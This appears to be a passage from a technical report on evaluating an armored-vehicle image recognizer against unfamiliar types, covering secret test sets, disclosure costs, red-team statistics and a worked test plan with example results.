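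Testers who keep a test set secret can still allow some outside checking by publishing the images once they have replaced the set. Before the evaluation, they publish a cryptographic hash of the image files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. After the images are released, other researchers can use the hash to confirm that these are the original files, and then repeat the test. This will not work for images that are classified because of what they show.

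Each disclosure also uses up part of the test. Suppose a tester has 59 randomly drawn types and reveals ten of them to the developer after every evaluation. The developer can then train on those ten. Even if the recognizer never fails on the rest, the upper bound on its failure rate rises because fewer unknown types remain to test it.

| Types still secret | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
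|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 49 | 6% |
| 39 | 7% |
| 29 | 10% |

These bounds are somewhat optimistic, because the developer has also seen overall scores that depend on the remaining types. The tester can prevent the decline by adding ten new types each time, which requires measuring them. Disclosing nothing would preserve the set but leave developers unable to fix the errors found in testing.

When a red team finds an unknown that the recognizer accepts, it proves that such objects exist but does not show how common they are. If a recognizer accepts one design in a thousand, a team that tries 3,000 random designs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A recognizer that accepts one in ten would also fail, but usually after far fewer attempts. The number of attempts before the first success is therefore more informative than the success itself, although a skilled team will need fewer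 attempts than a random search.

Chance can also make a red team's finds look harder to detect than they are. Suppose a team tests 50 object types, each with ten independent images, and the recognizer's true detection rate is 80 percent for every type. By chance alone, the worst of the 50 will score about 50 percent on average. Similarly, a developer who keeps the best-scoring of many versions will tend to overestimate how well it performs. The remedy is to take new images of the red team's object and measure its detection rate again.

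### A test plan for a ten-type library

Suppose a recognizer can identify ten types of armored vehicle, and its buyer wants to know how it will handle other types. The plan below uses all four methods. Its numbers of types are a compromise between cost and precision.

| Group | Who picks it | Size | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice unknowns | developer | any number | testers never score them |
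| Library vehicles | independent test team | 10 types, 2 new vehicles of each | same collections as the measured unknowns |
| Random draw | independent test team | 20 types | random selection from a written catalog |
| Close relatives | test team, with the users | 10 types, one for each library type | right answer written down beforehand |
| Threat list | intelligence staff | 12 types, including decoys | cut-off date; four-cell check for rendered types |
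| Red-team finds | opposing team | up to 5, from 200 attempts | new images of each find |

The developer first gives the test team a list of every vehicle type used in training or pretraining, and the team removes those types from the three groups of unknowns it will score. It should also remove any overlap between those groups. The developer then sets the threshold, using library images and practice unknowns, and hands over the finished recognizer. The test team tries the software on a few library images to check that it runs. After that, nobody changes anything until the test is over.

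The team images each measured type at two or more sites, using at least two vehicles where it can get them. It images the library vehicles at the same sites, on ground that was not in the training data, and runs the erased-vehicle check for background clues. It also tests the complete system, including the prescreener, on whole scenes. If the team excludes any images, for example because netting hides the vehicle, it reports how many from each group.

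The red team works last because its attempts reveal a lot about the recognizer and its finds will probably prompt changes. It may use the recognizer's answers but not the sequestered images. Developers can see the red team's finds afterward. Most of the random draw stays secret for testing the next version.

Suppose the test gives these results, with failure defined as a detection rate below 80 percent:

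| Group | Average detection rate | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 88% | 1 of 20 types failed, so at most 22% of the catalog would |
| Close relatives | 52% | rate for each type, and which library name it received |
| Threat list | 71% | rate for each type, and an average weighted by expected use |
| Red-team finds | 8% | attempts needed, and rates on the new images |

Averaging all 47 types would give 67 percent, which does not describe the recognizer's performance against any opponent. The average would also depend on when the red team stopped. If the red team had found two types instead of five, at the same 8 percent, the same recognizer would average 72 percent.

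The buyer learns something different from each group. The random draw supports a claim about vehicles in the catalog and is the only group that justifies a statistical bound. The close relatives show how often the recognizer confuses a library type with its nearest neighbor. The threat list gives the best forecast for a particular opponent, to the extent that the intelligence is right. The red-team finds show what that opponent might gain by adapting. The report should also give the false rejection rate at each site and the accuracy of the library names.

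If measuring 42 types is too expensive, a buyer who faces one well-understood opponent could drop most of the random draw and keep the threat list. A buyer who plans to use the recognizer in many countries should keep the random draw and drop most of the threat list, since no single list would cover all of those countries. In either case, the red team can work mainly with rendered vehicles and decoys, and build physical copies only of the designs that the recognizer accepts.
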